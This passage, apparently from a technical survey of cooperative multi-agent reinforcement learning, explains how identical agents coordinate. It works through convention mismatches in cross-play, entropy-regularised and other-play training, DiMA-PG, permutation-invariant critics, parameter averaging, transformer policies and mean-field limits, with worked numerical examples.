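All three methods that reach 49 depend on a convention, and separately trained teams may adopt different ones. Whenever the numbering or the order differs, the problem described earlier arises, and two robots from different pairs both treat Rich as theirs. Shared random numbers do not prevent this. Suppose one robot comes from a team in which the lower number leaves, and its partner from a team in which the higher number leaves. Both leave when the first robot has the lower number, and both stay otherwise. If they disagree in the same way at Poor, they never separate, and their return from (Rich, Rich) is 26.5, compared with 47.4 for private randomness, which requires no agreement about who leaves.

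Self-play return is the return of agents that trained together, and cross-play return is the return of agents from separate training runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference with a one-step game. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Second agent: action 1 | Second agent: action 2 | Second agent: action 3 |
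|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| First agent: action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| First agent: action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A team that trains together can earn 2 by always choosing action 1 or by always choosing action 2. Nothing in the game favours either convention. If half of all teams learn each one, two agents from randomly chosen teams earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. If every team chose action 3, every pair would earn 1.

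Swapping actions 1 and 2 throughout leaves the payoffs unchanged, so the symmetry here is between actions rather than agents. "Always action 3" is the best joint policy that this swap also leaves unchanged. Sharing a policy within a team does not determine which convention to use, because both conventions are shared policies.

Forkel and colleagues found that an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, like the one described earlier, can lead all teams to the same policy. Without the bonus, the game above has two equally good conventions, and which one a team learns depends on where training starts. Entropy alone is highest at only one policy, which gives all actions equal probability. A large enough $\alpha$ leaves only one point at which training could stop.

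Their theorem holds for every Dec-POMDP with finitely many steps. Above some threshold value of $\alpha$, training converges to the same joint policy from every starting point, and this policy respects all symmetries of the problem, so separately trained teams are fully compatible.

The proof assumes that the policy is a table with one entry per history and action, and that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy gradients and finite steps, but that part contained a mistake, and the current version states it as a conjecture.

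In the game above, the threshold is between 1.0 and 1.2. At $\alpha = 1.2$, each agent chooses action 3 with probability 0.44 and the other two with probability 0.28 each. The agents earn only 0.69 on average because the bonus keeps them too random. But action 3 is now the most probable, so if the agents always take their most probable action after training, they earn 1.

Forkel and colleagues' bonus rewards randomness only at the decision where it occurs. The theorem fails if the objective also rewards agents for reaching situations with more randomness later. In their modified game, agents who earn 2 then choose freely among ten meaningless actions. The agents can collect more entropy by first agreeing on action 1 or on action 2, so a larger bonus makes these arbitrary conventions more attractive.

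Even the correct version can miss the best compatible policy, as a second example shows. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one −10. Alice can switch a light on or off without penalty, or give up some reward to reveal the pet to Bob. Either player can also end the game for a reward of 1. Teams that train together use the light and earn 10, but half of them use "on" for the cat and half for the dog, and a pair with opposite codes earns −10. The best policy without an arbitrary code is to reveal the pet.

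If revealing costs 3, this policy earns 7, and Forkel and colleagues found it by training with $\alpha$ between 8.1 and 8.5. If revealing costs 8, the policy still earns 2, which is more than the 1 for ending the game, but training with high entropy no longer finds it. At $\alpha = 8.3$, Bob is so random that he guesses right only 70 per cent of the time after seeing the pet, and his reply is worth 6.6 on average. Revealing is then worth $6.6 - 3 = 3.6$ when it costs 3 but $6.6 - 8 = -1.4$ when it costs 8, so Alice ends the game in the second case. Below the threshold, the teams return to their incompatible codes.

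In large games the method works better than this example suggests. Forkel and colleagues compared networks trained with different bonuses on the two-player version of Hanabi, a card game with clues. With $\alpha = 0.01$, teams scored 24.5 out of 25 in self-play and 15.5 in cross-play. With $\alpha = 0.05$, they scored 24.5 in both. With five players, teams trained with the low bonus scored only 0.3 in cross-play, while $\alpha = 0.08$ raised the score to 21.3, or 23.6 with a different network. But in Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents hardly learned to play.

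A different approach, called other-play, trains each agent with partners that use relabelled versions of its own policy. An agent that relies on an arbitrary code then often fails in training, so it learns to avoid the code. The designer must choose which relabellings to use, usually the symmetries of the environment, but small details can break these symmetries. If a correct guess of "dog" earned 11 instead of 10, swapping the pets would change the rewards, and the pet game would have no symmetry left. Yet teams would still settle on one of two incompatible codes of equal value.

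Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, therefore look for relabellings of actions and observations that turn the best self-play policies into other policies with the same expected return. These include every symmetry of the environment, but also relabellings that change individual rewards, such as swapping the two codes when the pets have different values. An algorithm can learn them from trained policies, without knowing the rules of the environment. In a version of the pet game with a penalty of 5 for revealing the pet, agents trained with these relabellings correctly reveal it and average 5.5.

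Muglich and colleagues compared three groups of five teams in two-player Hanabi. The cross-play score was 4.0 with ordinary training, 8.6 with other-play using all 120 relabellings of the card colours, and 21.6 with other-play using 11 learned relabellings, with little change in self-play. The result in the cooking game Overcooked V2 is less encouraging. Cross-play rose from 6.7 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162 to 28, so the gap between them narrowed mostly because the agents did worse with familiar partners.

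Relabelling the actions cannot settle every convention. Suppose that two agents each pull one of three levers, twice, and earn 1 whenever they match. If their first choices differ, both can pull the unused lever and be sure to match the second time. With only two levers, a mismatch leaves no unused lever, and even after a match each agent can either repeat its choice or switch. Either works if the partner does the same. Renaming the levers does not turn "repeat" into "switch", so other-play treats them as unrelated policies and gives no reason to prefer one. Agents from different teams may therefore choose differently.

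## Learning a policy for a team

The two-site values came from known transition rules and rewards. A learning algorithm has only sample runs, from which it must find one policy that every agent can execute and that raises the team's return. Khan and colleagues proposed such an algorithm in 2018, Distributed Multi-Agent Policy Gradient (DiMA-PG). Later designs differ from it mainly in how an agent learns about its effect on the others and in how they use the fact that the agents are interchangeable.

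### Gradients and critics

A policy gradient method gives the policy adjustable parameters $\theta$, usually the weights of a neural network. It runs the policy, observes the return $R$, and changes $\theta$ so that the actions of good runs become more likely:

$$
\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].
$$

The transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the gradient formula and the algorithm does not need them. The simplest version, REINFORCE, estimates the gradient by averaging the bracketed term over a batch of runs.

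Suppose that in the one-time decision at Rich, robot 2 always stays and robot 1 leaves with probability 0.2. The team return is 49 if robot 1 leaves and 40 if it stays. The derivative of the log probability is $1/0.2 = 5$ for leaving and $-1/0.8 = -1.25$ for staying, so a single run gives an estimate of either 245 or −50. The average is $0.2 \times 245 - 0.8 \times 50 = 9$, which is the correct gradient, but both estimates are far from it. Subtracting the average return of 41.8 first changes the two estimates to 36 and 2.25, which still average 9 but are much less spread out.

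Such reference values come from a critic, a second function trained to predict the return from a state, or from a state and an action. After each step, the training algorithm compares the critic's prediction with the reward received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. Suppose the critic values (Rich, Rich) at 45 and (Poor, Rich) at 50. If robot 1 moves to Poor and the team receives a reward of 4, the new estimate is $4 + 0.9 \times 50 = 49$. The difference of 4 between 49 and 45 is the temporal-difference error, and the algorithm raises the critic's value for (Rich, Rich) by a fraction of it. Methods that train a policy and a critic together are called actor-critic methods, where the actor is the policy. In a team, the critic can use every agent's state and action during training, even if the actors will later have less information.

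### DiMA-PG

Khan and colleagues start from the problem of maximising the sum of the agents' expected returns over one shared $\theta$. They give each agent its own copy $\theta_n$ and add the constraint that every copy equals $\theta$. Let $L_n(\theta, \theta_n)$ be agent $n$'s expected return when it follows its copy and everyone else follows the central policy. One round of the algorithm has four steps:

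1. All agents run the central policy $\theta$.
2. Each agent improves its copy on its own return, with the others held at $\theta$: $\theta_n = \theta + \alpha \nabla_{\theta_n} L_n(\theta, \theta_n)$.
3. For each agent, the algorithm collects new runs in which that agent follows $\theta_n$ and the others still follow $\theta$.
4. The central policy moves up the gradient of the sum: $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon \nabla_\theta \sum_n L_n(\theta, \theta_n)$.

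Because the second step holds the other agents fixed, the learning agent faces an ordinary MDP, without the non-stationarity that arises when several agents learn at once. In practice, Khan and colleagues take three of these gradient steps for each copy and use 25 runs per update.

The second step uses only the part of the team gradient that describes an agent's effect on its own return. The fourth step also includes its effect on teammates. In that step, $\theta$ is both the starting point of agent $n$'s copy and the policy of all its teammates, so the gradient includes how the teammates' behaviour changes agent $n$'s return.

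The one-time decision shows this in numbers. Let the parameter be the probability of leaving Rich. If robot $n$ leaves with probability $x$ and the other with probability $q$, robot $n$'s expected return is

$$
L_n = 20 - 9x + 18q - 22.5\,xq.
$$

Suppose that both robots start with a probability of 0.1 of leaving and that all step sizes are 0.001. The derivative with respect to $x$ is −11.25, so each copy's probability of leaving falls to 0.0888. For the central update, the derivative through the other robot's behaviour is $18 - 22.5 \times 0.0888 = 16.0$, and the derivative through the robot's own copy is −11.0. The total is 5.0 per robot, or 10.0 for both, which raises the central probability to 0.110. The exact team gradient at the starting probability is 9, so the central policy moves in the right direction even though both copies moved in the wrong one.

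If the algorithm omitted the 16.0, the central gradient would be −22.0 and the robots would learn never to leave. Khan and colleagues' gradient formula for the fourth step allows this mistake because, for the new runs, it includes only the probabilities under the agent's improved copy. The full gradient also needs the probabilities of the teammates' actions under the central policy. The recorded runs include those actions, so the implementation could have used them.

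Another mismatch remains even with exact gradients. The central update maximises the return that agents would get after their selfish adjustments, but the finished team executes the unadjusted $\theta$. In the example, learning stops when the copies leave with probability 0.2, the best value, while the central policy leaves with probability 0.214. This difference barely lowers the team return. With a step size of 0.01 for the copies, however, the central policy stops at 0.374, where the team return is 40.4 rather than 41.8.

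Khan and colleagues note the resemblance to model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, which searches for parameters that a few gradient steps can adapt to any of several tasks. MAML, however, executes the adapted policy.

### What DiMA-PG approximates

The usual way to make the copies equal is to replace $\theta$ with the average of the central policy and all $N$ copies. This requires storing every copy, so Khan and colleagues instead discard the copies and start the next round from $\theta$.

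The central gradient also depends on how each copy's improvement changes with $\theta$. In the example, this dependence is a single factor, 0.9775 instead of 1. For a neural network, it is a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Khan and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck of their method. They approximate the second derivatives and use only small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units.

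They also treat the improved copy as an exact function of the central policy and the data, although it depends on random runs. They estimate all remaining expectations by averaging over samples.

### The 2018 experiments

The main test was cooperative navigation, the task with as many goals as agents. Khan and colleagues compared DiMA-PG with MADDPG, a 2017 algorithm in which every agent has its own actor and a critic that receives information from all agents. They also compared it with two standard single-agent algorithms, A3C and TRPO, each using one network that mapped all observations to all actions. They trained each algorithm five times with different random seeds.

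With three agents, the joint A3C network learned quickly and did very well, while MADDPG and the joint TRPO network needed 300,000 to 400,000 episodes. With ten agents, only DiMA-PG learned quickly. The table gives the lowest reward of any agent after training, averaged over 100 episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Policy that the agents execute | 3 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Common policy $\theta$ | −34.8 | −8 |
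| Each agent's adapted copy | −37.19 | −8.5 |
| One agent's policy, copied to all | −44.17 | −56.3 |

The common policy and the adapted copies score almost the same, which Khan and colleagues take as confirmation that identical agents need similar parameters. The last row is a weak comparison because an agent trained alone never had to share the goals. None of the baselines was a shared policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient, so the experiment does not separate the benefit of DiMA-PG's adapted copies from the benefit of sharing a policy.

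The score is also the minimum over agents rather than the team sum that defines the model. Khan and colleagues set up only the two joint networks to maximise this minimum, which should have favoured those networks. Their failure with ten agents is therefore more likely due to the size of the joint action space.

The other two tasks are not team problems. In predator-prey, each population may be a team, but the two are opponents, because predators gain reward when they touch the prey and the prey lose reward. Khan and colleagues trained one policy per population, and their predators got more reward than those trained with the other algorithms, with both three and twelve predators.

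In the survival task, hundreds of agents compete for 160 pieces of food worth 5 each and can attack one another. With 230 agents, the food ran out and 227 agents survived. With 630, the food also ran out, but only 490 survived because agents far from the food formed groups and killed others. A team objective that sums the agents' rewards would not necessarily discourage this. An agent that attacks as part of a group earns 1 and an agent that dies loses 1, so two attackers together can gain more than their victim loses.

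The reported average rewards, 946 and 674, are probably team totals, since all the food together is worth only 800. If so, each agent earned about 4.1 on average in the smaller population and 1.1 in the larger one. Khan and colleagues considered it infeasible to train the other algorithms at this scale, so the task shows that DiMA-PG can run with 630 agents but not how it compares with other methods.

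### A critic that ignores the order of the agents

MADDPG's critic takes the agents' observations and actions as one long list. An ordinary network gives different outputs for (Rich, Poor) and (Poor, Rich) until it has learned from data that they have the same value. Fifteen agents can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways. *PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019) presents a permutation-invariant critic, which gives the same output for every ordering.

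Each layer of their network holds a vector $h_i$ for every agent and updates it with two weight matrices that all agents share:

$$
h_i' = \sigma\Big( W_{\text{self}}\, h_i + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j \neq i} W_{\text{other}}\, h_j \Big).
$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Swapping two agents only swaps their vectors. After the last layer, the network takes the maximum of each entry over the agents, so its output does not depend on their order.

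Suppose Rich is encoded as 1 and Poor as 0, the two weights are 2 and 1, and $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The state (Rich, Poor) gives the vectors 2 and 0.5, and (Poor, Rich) gives 0.5 and 2. The maximum is 2 for both states.

Because the agents share weights, the critic does not have to grow with the team. With 100 agents, it had about 46,000 parameters, compared with 413,000 for the ordinary critic. The table gives average rewards in cooperative navigation, where all agents receive the same reward and higher is better.

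| Agents | Ordinary critic | Ordinary critic, shuffled data | Invariant critic | Loss reduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −363 | −362 | −356 | 2% |
| 6 | −3,943 | −4,025 | −3,383 | 14% |
| 15 | −6,490 | −6,280 | −1,999 | 69% |
| 30 | −20,722 | −21,205 | −11,363 | 45% |
| 100 | −128,100 | −128,024 | −71,495 | 44% |
| 200 | −502,349 | −509,963 | −436,215 | 13% |

With three agents, the difference between the two critics is within the noise of five training runs. The invariant critic is clearly better in larger teams, but its advantage peaks at 15 agents. Training the ordinary critic on randomly reordered data, a much simpler way to teach it the symmetry, had almost no effect.

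Liu and colleagues also tried computing each agent's vector using only its nearest neighbours. In a task with 15 predators, the reward was 10,239 when each vector used all the other agents, but 3,163 when it used only six neighbours. For teams with two kinds of agent, they add a short learned vector that marks each agent's kind. This is similar to recording a robot's type in its local state, which restores the symmetry of the transitions.

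An invariant critic is accurate only if the true value is invariant. The optimal value is invariant, as shown earlier, and so is the value of any policy that treats the agents alike. The value of a policy that gives agents fixed, numbered roles may not be.

### Averaging parameters instead of training centrally

DiMA-PG and the invariant critic both rely on a central trainer that sees everything. Chen, Li and Zhang removed it in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*. Every agent keeps its own actor and its own critic. After each step, an agent updates both, using only its own reward for the critic, and then replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and the other agents':

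$$
\omega^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\, \tilde\omega^j, \qquad \theta^i \leftarrow \sum_j c(i,j)\, \tilde\theta^j.
$$

The tilde marks parameters after the local update. The critics' parameters are $\omega$ and the actors' are $\theta$. The weights $c(i,j)$ that agent $i$ uses add up to 1.

Averaging the critics lets each agent account for its effect on the others. In (Rich, Poor) the robots earn 4 and 1. If both critics start at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards the reward, ignoring future rewards, they reach 0.4 and 0.1. Averaging sets both to 0.25, the same value one critic would reach by learning from the average reward of 2.5. Each robot's actor therefore learns from an estimate of the team's return, even though neither robot sees the other's reward.

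Chen, Li and Zhang extend a 2018 method that averaged only the critics, and they average the actors as well. This makes sense if a shared policy can be optimal, which is why the theorem on sharing was needed. They prove that all agents converge to the same critic and policy. The proof requires critics that are linear in fixed features, agents that see the full state, and step sizes that shrink faster for the actors than for the critics. The common policy is a stationary point, so it may be a poor local optimum, and how fast the agents reach it is an open question.

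The practical version uses neural networks, and each agent sees only its ten nearest teammates. Two learned mechanisms limit communication. The first selects the neighbours whose observations and actions an agent's critic will use, and it learned to favour the nearest. With a target rate of 50 per cent, agents in the 15-agent navigation task contacted each of the five nearest teammates more than 75 per cent of the time, the sixth about 25 per cent and the others almost never. The second determines after each episode whether to average parameters, and with whom, based on how well recent episodes went. The probability of averaging fell from around one half to less than 10 per cent during training.

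Chen, Li and Zhang tested this with 15 and 30 agents on navigation, pushing a large ball, and catching prey that the environment controlled. They built all versions on the permutation-invariant critic. In every task, agents that exchanged everything did much better than agents that exchanged nothing. The version with few messages came close to full exchange in several tasks and beat random exchange of the same volume in almost all.

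Averaging the actors had a less consistent effect. It always helped when the agents exchanged few messages, but when every agent communicated with every other, averaging could slow or worsen learning, most visibly in the predator task. Chen, Li and Zhang suggest that constant averaging harms exploration, since agents that always behave alike try fewer things and settle into worse local optima. They did not test this explanation, but it fits a result with 15 agents, in which occasional averaging beat full averaging in the same task. So a theorem that a shared policy can be optimal does not imply that agents should share one throughout training.

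### One transformer for the whole team

By 2026 many designs used transformers, networks in which each element of a sequence can draw on every other through a mechanism called attention. The Multi-Agent Transformer of 2022 reads all observations and then generates actions one agent at a time, so each agent can respond to the actions already chosen, and the result depends on the order in which the agents are processed.

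Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a one-step game. The team earns 100 if both agents choose B and 1 if both choose A. It loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A, and earns nothing in the reverse case. While agent 2 still chooses at random, agent 1 earns an average of 0 from B and 0.5 from A. Agent 1 may therefore stop choosing B before agent 2 has learned to choose it too.

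The Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT) treats the team as a single agent with a composite action. An encoder turns the observations into one vector per agent. It has no position embeddings, the numbers that normally mark each element's place in a transformer's input sequence, so reordering the agents only reorders the vectors. The network then compresses these vectors into one and refines it over several iterations, by default as many as there are agents, to produce a consensus vector $c$. All agents choose their actions simultaneously, each using its own vector and $c$. Training uses PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can change the policy, with one value estimate and one update for the whole team.

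The consensus vector is a deterministic function of the observations, which weakens the solution. The one-step game has only one situation, so at any point in training $c$ is the same each time the game is played, and the agents choose independently. If both almost always choose A, either would lower the reward by trying B alone, so training can get stuck on A. Zhao and colleagues explicitly claim no guarantee of reaching the best policy.

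CMAT also does not break ties. Two robots at Rich with identical observations have identical vectors and the same $c$, so they leave with the same probability. With only private randomness, the team can then achieve a value of at most 47.4, unless something in the observations distinguishes the robots.

Over five runs per task, CMAT did better than five other algorithms in most of nine scenarios from StarCraft, simulated robot bodies and football. After a further round of training with part of the network frozen, it did best in all nine, but this comparison favors CMAT somewhat because the further round started from fully trained networks. The scenarios include mixed StarCraft armies and agents that control different limbs, so the results support coordination through a shared vector more than they support treating identical agents identically.

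### When robustness means doing the same thing

Other designers keep labels for the agents and try to train the network not to depend on their order. Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, trained a transformer with identity and position embeddings on cooperative navigation. They penalized any difference between the network's output for the original order and its output for a shuffled order, after undoing the shuffle.

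A policy can reduce this penalty to zero by giving every agent the same output whatever the situation. Thakur and Singhal call this behaviour action collapse. They therefore also measured how often all agents took the same action. Each three-agent row in the table is an average over three training runs, and each four-agent row comes from one run.

| Agents | Weight of penalty | Return | Actions that change when the order changes | Steps in which all agents act alike |
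|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −34.7 | 50% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.01 | −41.8 | 20% | 74% |
| 3 | 0.05 | −34.1 | 11% | 88% |
| 4 | 0 | −58.4 | 33% | 58% |
| 4 | 0.0005 | −43.1 | 12% | 81% |
| 4 | 0.01 | −28.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 0.05 | −82.0 | 0% | 100% |

The penalty has the intended effect on the order, but the agents also become more alike. A weight of 0.01 removed all variety among four agents but left some among three. A bonus for differing actions helped only a little.

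The returns are harder to interpret. Thakur and Singhal report that the weight of 0.0005 gave the best four-agent return, but in their results the best return is −28.0, from the fully collapsed policy at 0.01. The other collapsed policy has the worst return, −82.0. Four agents that always move in the same direction cannot spread out over four landmarks, so such a team should not get the best score. The most likely explanation is that none of the four-agent policies had learned the task well, but a single run per setting is not enough to confirm this.

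Thakur and Singhal recommend networks that respect the symmetry by construction, such as attention without position embeddings, but they did not test one. Their evidence is against the penalty and does not show that a built-in symmetry would avoid collapse.

### Humanoid robots

Hu and colleagues tested their relabelling of recorded steps on teams of two or three simulated humanoid robots, which they model as a homogeneous Markov game. In the tasks, two robots carry a large box, two push a heavy one, or three walk to separate targets without colliding.

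All robots run the same policy, each on its own body readings and its own goal. The policy does not control the joints from scratch. It sets goals for skills that the robots have already learned, namely walking, reaching and squatting, and blends their outputs. For joint $k$, the command is

$$
u_k = \sum_{c} w_k^c\, u_k^c,
$$

where $u_k^c$ is what skill $c$ would do with that joint and the weights $w_k^c$ add up to 1. A critic that sees all robots guides the training, and the algorithm adds every relabelled copy of each recorded step.

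Hu and colleagues compared this with a single network that controls all robots together using the same skills, and with TeamHOI, which imitates recorded human movements. The table gives the share of 50 test episodes in which each method's best policy succeeded.

| Method | Carry (2 robots) | Push (2 robots) | Walk to targets (3 robots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared policy with relabelled data | 100% | 86% | 100% |
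| Shared policy without relabelled data | 6% | 76% | 86% |
| One network for all robots | 98% | 84% | 10% |
| TeamHOI | 96% | 78% | Did not learn |

In the carrying task, removing the relabelled data cut the success rate from 100 to 6 per cent, partly because of where the success threshold was set. The box had to end within 0.1 metres of its target, and its average distance was 0.02 metres with relabelling and 0.18 metres without it. Relabelling still helped in every task, presumably because the critic is an ordinary network that has to learn the symmetry.

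Shuffled data did not improve the ordinary critic in Liu and colleagues' much larger teams. The number of orderings may explain part of the difference. Two robots can be ordered in two ways and three robots in six, so Hu and colleagues could train on every ordering every time.

The environment also assigns each robot its own contact point on the box, or its own target, so the robots never have to break ties over who does what. The policies kept most of their performance under position errors of about two centimetres and control delays of up to 20 milliseconds, with success rates of 92, 74 and 98 per cent. All results are from simulation, with two training runs per task.

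### Looking beyond the team return

Khan and colleagues' choice of the minimum reward was an early sign that researchers want to know more about a team than its total reward. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) measured how much that total can leave out. In their test environment, agents choose tasks on a map, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same task, the nearest keeps it and the others lose a step. The environment counts every such failure to divide the work, the same problem the two robots have at Rich but on a larger scale.

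One study trained up to nine learning algorithms in each of nine configurations, with three to nine agents and 6 to 100 tasks. This gave 276 pairs of algorithms to compare. In 121 pairs, the returns differed by at most 1 per cent. Of these, 38 differed at least twofold in how often agents lost a step, and 31 differed at least twofold in how often agents chose the same task.

The reward did not penalise such conflicts directly, so Cardei and colleagues retrained three algorithms with a penalty for every agent that lost its task. Conflicts fell by 22.4 per cent for a factorised form of Q-learning, by 11.7 per cent for QMIX and by 3.8 per cent for agents that learned independently. The original return changed by less than 0.4 per cent in every case.

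In a collaborative Markov team, two policies with the same expected return are equally good by definition, however often the agents collide. If wasted steps matter, for example because they drain batteries, the reward should account for them. The measurements can help reveal when it doesn't. They may also help predict which of two equally good policies will perform worse when the team grows, since adding agents generally increased conflicts in these experiments.

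A low rate of blocked moves can be misleading on its own. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, agents trained with a central critic had 0.16 per cent of their moves cancelled because they blocked one another, compared with 2.27 per cent for agents trained independently. But the centrally trained agents made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the independently trained agents made 2.7.

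## Teams with very many agents

Counting the agents in each local state, instead of tracking each agent separately, keeps planning manageable for ten or twenty agents, but 1,000 agents with five local states still have about 42 billion possible sets of counts. For teams this large, a planner can replace the counts with proportions. If 650 of 1,000 robots are at Rich, or 6,500 of 10,000, the proportion is 65 per cent, and the same calculation works for both teams. The limiting problem as $N$ grows without bound, in which only the proportions matter, is called the mean-field limit.

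### From counts to proportions

In the two-robot example, each site yields a fixed total, so the reward per robot would approach zero as the team grew. Suppose instead that the yields grow with the team, and let $m$ be the share of robots at Rich. Each robot at Rich receives a reward of $6 - 4m$, and each robot at Poor receives $0.5 + m$. With two robots, these formulas give the original rewards of 4 and 2 at Rich, and 1 and 0.5 at Poor.

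The state of the whole team is now a distribution $\mu$, where $\mu(x)$ is the share of agents in local state $x$. The planner's action is a table $\theta(x,u)$, the share of all agents that are in local state $x$ and take action $u$. The entries for each $x$ have to add up to $\mu(x)$. If $T(x' \mid x,u,\mu)$ is the probability that a single agent moves from $x$ to $x'$, the next distribution and the average reward per agent are

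$$
\mu'(x') = \sum_{x,u} \theta(x,u)\, T(x' \mid x,u,\mu), \qquad R(\mu,\theta) = \sum_{x,u} \theta(x,u)\, r(x,u,\mu).
$$

These define an MDP over distributions, with the optimal value

$$
V(\mu) = \max_{\theta}\big[ R(\mu,\theta) + \gamma V(\mu') \big].
$$

Suppose that 80 per cent of the robots are at Rich, and that a quarter of the robots at each site change places. The share at Rich is then $0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65$ at the next step. The average reward is

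$$
m(6-4m) + (1-m)(0.5+m) = 0.5 + 6.5m - 5m^2,
$$

which is highest at $m = 0.65$, where each robot earns 2.61 on average. Moves are free and the team can reach this share in one step, so the best plan is to go there and stay. A team that starts entirely at Rich has a value of $2 + 9 \times 2.6125 = 25.5$ per robot.

The formula for $\mu'$ contains no randomness, although each agent may still move at random. If every move fails half the time and 10 robots try to leave Rich, anywhere from three to seven may well succeed. If 10,000 try, between 4,900 and 5,100 succeed about 95 per cent of the time. In the limit of infinitely many agents, exactly half succeed.

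### Optimal policies as the team grows

A controller of this MDP chooses proportions that separate agents have to produce. Sanjari and colleagues ask whether the agents can do so by all following one rule and randomising independently. Many earlier treatments of the limit assumed this and replaced the team with one representative agent, whose rewards and movements depend on the probability distribution of its own state. This problem is known as McKean–Vlasov control.

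The model is narrower than Khan and colleagues' definition. An agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, the current proportions and its own random noise, and the agents' starting states are drawn independently from one distribution. The model excludes two rovers that push the same obstacle, because each rover's next position depends on the other's action. It also excludes a fleet in unpredictable weather, because the weather affects all the agents at once.

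Sanjari and colleagues also assume that the sets of local states and actions are compact (for sets of numbers, closed and bounded), and that rewards and movements vary continuously with the state, the action and the proportions. Movements must be continuous for every fixed value of the noise. With only two sites, a robot's next site could then not depend on the proportions, because switching from one site to the other would be a jump. Their proof uses this condition to show that the transition probabilities vary continuously. A model with finitely many local states can have continuous transition probabilities without meeting this condition, so the results probably extend to such models.

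A finite team with full information has an optimal policy that treats agents alike and depends only on the current state, but the agents may need a shared source of randomness to carry it out. Sanjari and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that both start in state 1 and each choose 0 or 1 as their next state. At each of two steps, the team incurs a penalty equal to the squared distance between the proportions of agents in each state and an even split. The first penalty is 0.5 whatever the agents do. The second is zero if they choose different states. If they follow the same rule and randomise separately, the best they can do is flip fair coins, which makes the second penalty 0.25 on average.

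Sanjari and colleagues then let $N$ grow. They show that, along some sequence of growing team sizes, optimal finite-team policies that treat agents alike converge to an optimal policy for the infinite team. They also show that the infinite team has an optimal policy in which all agents follow the same rule and randomise independently.

For example, a common coin might pick exactly half of the $N$ agents to leave. The correlation between any two agents' choices is then $-1/(N-1)$. With two agents this is −1, because one leaves exactly when the other stays. With 100 agents it is about −0.01, so knowing that one agent leaves reveals almost nothing about another's choice. Private coins therefore approximate the common one very well in a large team.

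The general proof uses de Finetti's theorem, which applies to infinite sequences of random quantities whose joint probabilities do not depend on their order. Any such sequence can be generated by randomly drawing one probability distribution and then drawing every member independently from it. The first draw could still act as a common coin, but the optimal controller does not need one because its MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Each agent can carry out the controller's table by taking action $u$ in state $x$ with probability $\theta(x,u)/\mu(x)$. If the whole team starts at Rich, every robot leaves with probability 0.35.

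Each agent then needs to know only its own local state and the proportions. For the two sites, one broadcast number can replace the exchange of all local states. Sanjari and colleagues prove that, in the infinite team, knowing every agent's local state gives no further improvement. They also prove that the infinite team's policy is nearly optimal for a large finite team, even compared with policies that use all local states and shared randomness. The shortfall per agent goes to zero as $N$ grows, but they do not prove how fast. Part of it should shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$ if rewards and movements do not change too abruptly. Establishing a rate for the other part requires further conditions, which they leave to future work.

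### What a tie costs in a large team

If $N$ agents each flip a fair coin to choose between two sites, the number at the first site has variance $N/4$, so its share has standard deviation

$$
\frac{\sqrt{N/4}}{N} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}.
$$

This is 5 per cent for 100 agents and 0.5 per cent for 10,000. In Sanjari and colleagues' example, with the target kept at an even split, flipping private coins adds a penalty of $1/(2N)$, which falls from 0.25 for two agents to 0.005 for 100.

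The same happens at Rich and Poor. Suppose that at every step each robot, wherever it is, goes to Rich with probability 0.65 and to Poor otherwise. This rule is optimal in the limit. The table compares its value with the best that a controller can achieve when all robots start at Rich.

| Robots | Best value per robot | Value of the rule per robot | Loss per robot | Loss for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
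| 2 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 |
| 10 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 25.4 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.001 | 10.2 |

As the team grows, the loss per robot vanishes but the team's total loss does not, and a collaborative Markov team maximises the total. Results about the limit almost always concern the average. If the average fell short by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, the sum would fall short by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The rule is also a poor choice for two robots. With the shared policy calculated earlier, they earn 23.7 each because they stop moving once they are apart.

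Large teams can improve on the rule in the same way, by using the actual proportions to correct their errors. Suppose 10,000 robots should split evenly between two sites. If each flips its own coin, one site typically ends up with about 50 too many. Each robot there can then move with a probability of about 1 per cent. On average 50 leave, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the error shrinks to about 7 robots. Another round reduces it to two or three.

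*Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* shows that convex teams such as the two pumps lose no performance when all agents use the same rule, however many agents there are.

A large team can also lose nearly all of the reward, as in the earlier game that gives a reward of 1 only for an exactly even split. Agents with private coins succeed 8 per cent of the time in a team of 100, 2.5 per cent in a team of 1,000 and 0.8 per cent in a team of 10,000. The share at each site gets closer to one half as the team grows, but the probability of an exactly even split goes to zero. If the reward instead falls in proportion to the imbalance, from 1 for an even split to 0 when all agents are at one site, 100 agents with private coins average 0.92.

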